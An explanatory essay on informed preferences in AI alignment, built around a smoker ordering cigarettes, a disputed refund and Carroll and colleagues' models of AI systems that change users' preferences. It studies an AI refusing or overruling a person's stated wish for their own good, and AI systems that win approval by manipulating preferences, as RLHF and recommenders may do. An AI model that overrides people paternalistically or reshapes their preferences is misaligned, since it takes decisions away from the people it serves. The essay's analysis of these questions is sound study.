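- It can tell the smoker about the health risks and ask whether they still want the cigarettes.

### Means and ends

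People want some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to. De Font-Reaulx represents this by splitting the value of an outcome o into two parts:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o might affect. If x either happens or does not, its term simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] · [V(x) − V(not x)]

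The probabilities are the person's own beliefs, so a false belief about consequences distorts the impact but not r(o).

For example, suppose the smoker gets 2 units of value from the pleasure of smoking and would lose 100 from a serious illness. They think smoking doesn't affect their chance of illness, so they value it at 2. If it really raises that chance by 0.2, its value to them is 2 − 0.2 × 100 = −18. Correcting the belief removes the wish to smoke, although the smoker cares about pleasure and health as much as before. Someone who gets 30 units from smoking would still value it at 10 after learning the truth, so their informed preference would be to keep smoking.

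An AI therefore needs to know why a person wants something. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, Miriam gets a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu. An AI that watches her might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated. It would keep booking the shot even in a year when the vaccine didn't work. An AI that knew her reason would look for another way to protect her.

A corrected belief can also change what someone wants for its own sake. A collector who loves looking at a painting may stop enjoying it after learning it is a forgery. An AI can use the distinction between means and ends to predict which desires are likely to change, but it may still have to ask the person.

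### What asking is worth

The assistant may not know how much the smoker enjoys smoking. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the pleasure is worth 2 and a 30% chance that it is worth 30. Using the real health risk, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Pleasure worth 2 | Pleasure worth 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the order | −18 | 10 | −9.6 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inform and ask, if the smoker believes the facts | 0 | 10 | 3 |

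Informing the smoker is best if they believe the assistant and the conversation reduces utility by less than 3. If they don't believe the assistant, they will repeat the request, and an assistant that always follows the answer will get an average utility of −9.6, the same as if it had said nothing. Informing is better than refusing only if the chance that the smoker believes the facts is above 76%.

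An AI that considered only these values would consult people likely to accept its facts and overrule those who weren't. The calculation leaves out the smoker's interest in deciding for themselves. Much of the dispute about informed preferences is over whether that interest should count, and how much.

### The case for informed preferences

Philosophers developed the idea as an account of what is good for a person. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person thinks about the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. The smoker's desire would probably not survive this.

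Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead, and Railton holds that this is why clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

Both accounts explain, without relying on anyone else's idea of a good life, how people can want things that are bad for them. An assistant that follows informed preferences refuses to order the cigarettes because the smoker cares about their own health. It would have no reason to refuse someone who understood the risk and still wanted to smoke, even if its developers disapproved.

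### Objections and replies

An AI may not know what an informed person would want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, quote Brandt's description of an ideal judge as "fully informed and vividly imaginative", impartial and calm. They doubt that anyone could reach such a state, so an AI could never collect feedback from someone in it.

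But the assistant only has to predict what the smoker would do if the beliefs that matter to this choice were corrected and everything else about the smoker stayed the same. It doesn't have to predict what an all-knowing smoker would do. A friend can often make this kind of prediction. It is much harder when other beliefs depend on the mistaken one, as when predicting what a devout person would want if they lost their faith.

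Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that full information might change someone so much that the informed version's wishes would have no authority over the actual person's life. Railton's account partly answers this, because it asks what the informed Lonnie would want for the real Lonnie rather than for himself. But the informed Lonnie still has to care about what matters to the real one, and information alone doesn't guarantee that. The objection has little force against correcting a single belief about smoking, since people learn such facts every day without becoming someone else.

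A harder objection to answer is that overriding a stated wish for someone's own good is paternalistic, because it treats them as unfit to decide even if the AI has the facts right. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of survey respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence its users. Many wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias.

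Defenders of informed preferences can reply that some interventions give people what they want. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the harm is uncertain, Mill thinks the official should only warn him, because the man alone can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk.

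By this standard, the assistant should tell the smoker about the risk and then respect their decision, because there is time for a warning, the illness is only a possibility, and the smoker knows best how much they enjoy smoking. The respondents' objections to influence also limit how the assistant should inform people. It can state the risk once, with the supporting evidence, but daily warnings would be an attempt to steer the decision.

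If the smoker understands and accepts the facts but still wants the cigarettes, the informed preference and the stated wish agree. If the smoker rejects the facts, the preference and the wish still conflict, and the assistant has to choose between them. Declining to help is then less paternalistic than preventing the purchase, because the smoker can still go to a shop, but it becomes more paternalistic if the smoker depends on the AI for everything they buy.

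### Shared tastes with different beliefs

An AI that shared all of a person's tastes could still have reason to overrule that person, because it would calculate expected values from its own beliefs. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, ν is the expected value of an action, p is a person's beliefs and u is their taste for outcomes.

In an example from the paper, an employee of an online shop has to decide whether to refund a customer who reports a faulty product. Suppose the employee and the AI agree on the following values:

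| Action | Customer is honest | Customer is lying |
|---|---|---|
| Refund immediately | 4 | −10 |
| Inspect the product first | 2 | −2 |
| Refuse a refund | −6 | 0 |

The employee has spoken to the customer and is 90% sure the customer is honest, which makes an immediate refund worth 2.6, an inspection 1.6 and a refusal −5.4. The AI has seen the customer's past claims and puts the chance of honesty at 50%, which makes an inspection worth 0 and the other two options −3 each. The employee would give an immediate refund and the AI would ask for the product back to inspect it, although both assign the same value to each outcome.

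More data about the employee's preferences cannot settle this disagreement, because the AI already knows them. The robot in the paper learns ν without separating p from u, so its estimates include the employee's beliefs and it would tend to recommend the refund. An AI that inferred u separately and combined it with its own p would recommend an inspection.

The paper proves that a robot that is unsure of a rational person's utility always does best to defer to them, as long as communication is free. This guarantee does not extend to the second AI, because the proof assumes that the person chooses the action with the higher ν and that the robot values actions by the same ν. The second AI expects the employee to choose the refund, which the AI values at −3, so it calculates that deferring is worse than insisting on an inspection.

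The AI may be wrong. Its records may be out of date, and the employee may have learned something from the customer that the records leave out. If the AI shows the employee the past claims and asks what the customer said, both can update their beliefs, which may resolve their disagreement.

Even a small penalty for communicating can discourage this exchange. In the paper's model, a robot that is certain of a person's utility never defers to them if sending messages carries a penalty. The paper therefore advises people who want to keep supervising a robot not to penalise it for asking.

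### When the preference changes too

In the models discussed so far, new information changes what people believe but not what they ultimately care about. Carroll and colleagues model the more general case, in which an AI can also change a person's preferences. They replace the single reward function R with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind. θ can include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because existing methods of learning rewards do not reliably separate them.

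They think a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change in the reward function. A developer could instead judge every outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct, which also stops the AI from scoring better by deceiving the person. This works for the smoker, who cared about their health all along. It does not help when a person would want different things in two states of mind, even with the same accurate beliefs in both.

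In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can encourage her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want encouragement. If the trainer encourages her anyway, she becomes energetic and wants it to continue, even on days when she is tired. Whenever the trainer leaves her alone, she becomes tired again. The paper gives these values to each action:

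| | Encourage | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | −100 | 10 |
| Energetic Diana | 100 | −100 |

Over three sessions, the trainer's best policy depends on which preference the developer uses to judge it:

| Preference used | Encourage every time | Never encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Diana's at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Diana's at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Diana's at each session | 100 | 30 |

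If the trainer never encourages her, Diana is still tired at the end, so the right-hand column is the same in every row.

### Judging by the earlier or the later preference

Judging the AI trainer by Diana's earlier preference protects her from being changed to suit the trainer, but it also leaves her on the sofa, which is unwelcome if the energetic Diana is closer to the person she wants to be. Judging it by her later preference gets her moving, but lets the AI gain her approval by changing what she prefers.

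Carroll and colleagues show the danger with a second example, which has exactly the same numbers as Diana's. Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more of them. The AI should leave him alone according to his earlier preference, but turn him into a conspiracy theorist according to his later one. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and many would want it to encourage Diana, but no rule that uses only the numbers can do both.

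Carroll and colleagues' argument requires only that the two cases could have different answers. They do not insist that encouraging Diana is right. She may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace, and encouraging her would then be paternalistic.

The choice of rule also matters for existing systems. According to Carroll and colleagues, standard RLHF for language models resembles judging by the later preference, because raters evaluate an answer after it may have influenced them. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble judging by the preference at each moment. Under that rule too, the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead.

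Acting on a person's earlier preferences is not always safer than acting on their later ones. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his preferences, an AI that acts on those preferences will keep him that way and try to bring him back if he loses interest. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. An AI that follows his original ambition makes him miserable by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there.

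Another, more cautious rule lets the AI act only if its policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI must choose one that no other passing policy beats under one of these preferences without doing worse under another. For Diana and Bob, the rule recommends doing nothing, because encouragement is worse under the tired Diana's preferences and conspiracy theories are worse under Bob's original ones. The rule therefore protects Bob but also prevents the AI from helping Diana.

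*Constructive Alignment* criticises this rule because doing nothing always passes its first test. The criticism is fair for people with sharply conflicting preferences, but the second test rules out doing nothing if some policy is better than doing nothing for at least one possible preference and worse for none.

### Judging by how the preference changed

The difference between Diana and Bob may lie in how the AI changes them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. If people change their minds after considering all the information, their later decisions reflect well-formed preferences. So an AI has to understand what caused a change before it can decide which preference to follow.

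*Constructive Alignment* turns this idea into limits on what an AI may do to people while it tries to improve their wellbeing. It represents beliefs and preferences separately, so it can set different limits for each. Four of its five limits affect Diana and Bob in different ways:

- Epistemic integrity. The AI must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This rules out feeding Bob false conspiracy theories but allows a trainer to give Diana accurate information about exercise. It would also allow the trainer to shame her with unflattering but genuine photographs, because the rule covers only factual errors.
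- Bounded influence. This limit on how far and how fast preferences may move from a baseline slows Bob's conversion, but it slows Diana's progress equally.
- Reflective endorsement. The person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened when they look back on it with their final preferences. Both Diana and Bob would approve, so on its own this limit has the same weakness as judging by the later preference.
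- Inner coherence. The AI must limit conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values. Encouragement helps if Diana is already committed to getting fit. But the trainer could also reduce the conflict by persuading her to give up that commitment.

Under the fifth limit, the AI should keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want. For example, an AI fitness trainer could suggest a ten-minute walk before persuading Diana to buy an expensive annual membership.

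The formula for bounded influence adds up the distance from the baseline at every time step and requires the total to stay below a fixed budget B. Suppose Diana's preferences move 0.5 from the baseline and stay there. The total is 5 after 10 steps and 50 after 100. Awkwardly, a lasting improvement therefore uses more of the budget than a brief one, and it will exceed any fixed budget if it lasts long enough.

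The baseline can also give the wrong answer. Without the AI, an addicted smoker would probably keep wanting cigarettes, so limiting departures from that baseline would restrict an AI that helped them quit. The paper acknowledges this problem for addiction, discrimination and violence, and says intervention may be necessary in these cases to preserve people's agency. It allows other baselines, such as a human tutor's influence in education, but it leaves open how to set the limits and measure preferences, and it reports no experiments.

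Judging the process at least uses information that the other rules ignore. It can distinguish Bob from Diana because only one of them acquired false beliefs, but it doesn't decide every case, because two people can reach different preferences through equally honest discussions.

An AI could also ask people in advance which changes they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can evaluate a change from one preference to another. Diana might give the trainer permission to encourage her when she is tired, while Bob would refuse to be shown conspiracy theories.

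Advance permission is useful evidence, but people can withdraw it. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant could have asked at the start what to do if she changed her mind. If she had chosen a one-day delay, for example, it could remind her of her original reasons, wait a day and then do as she asks.
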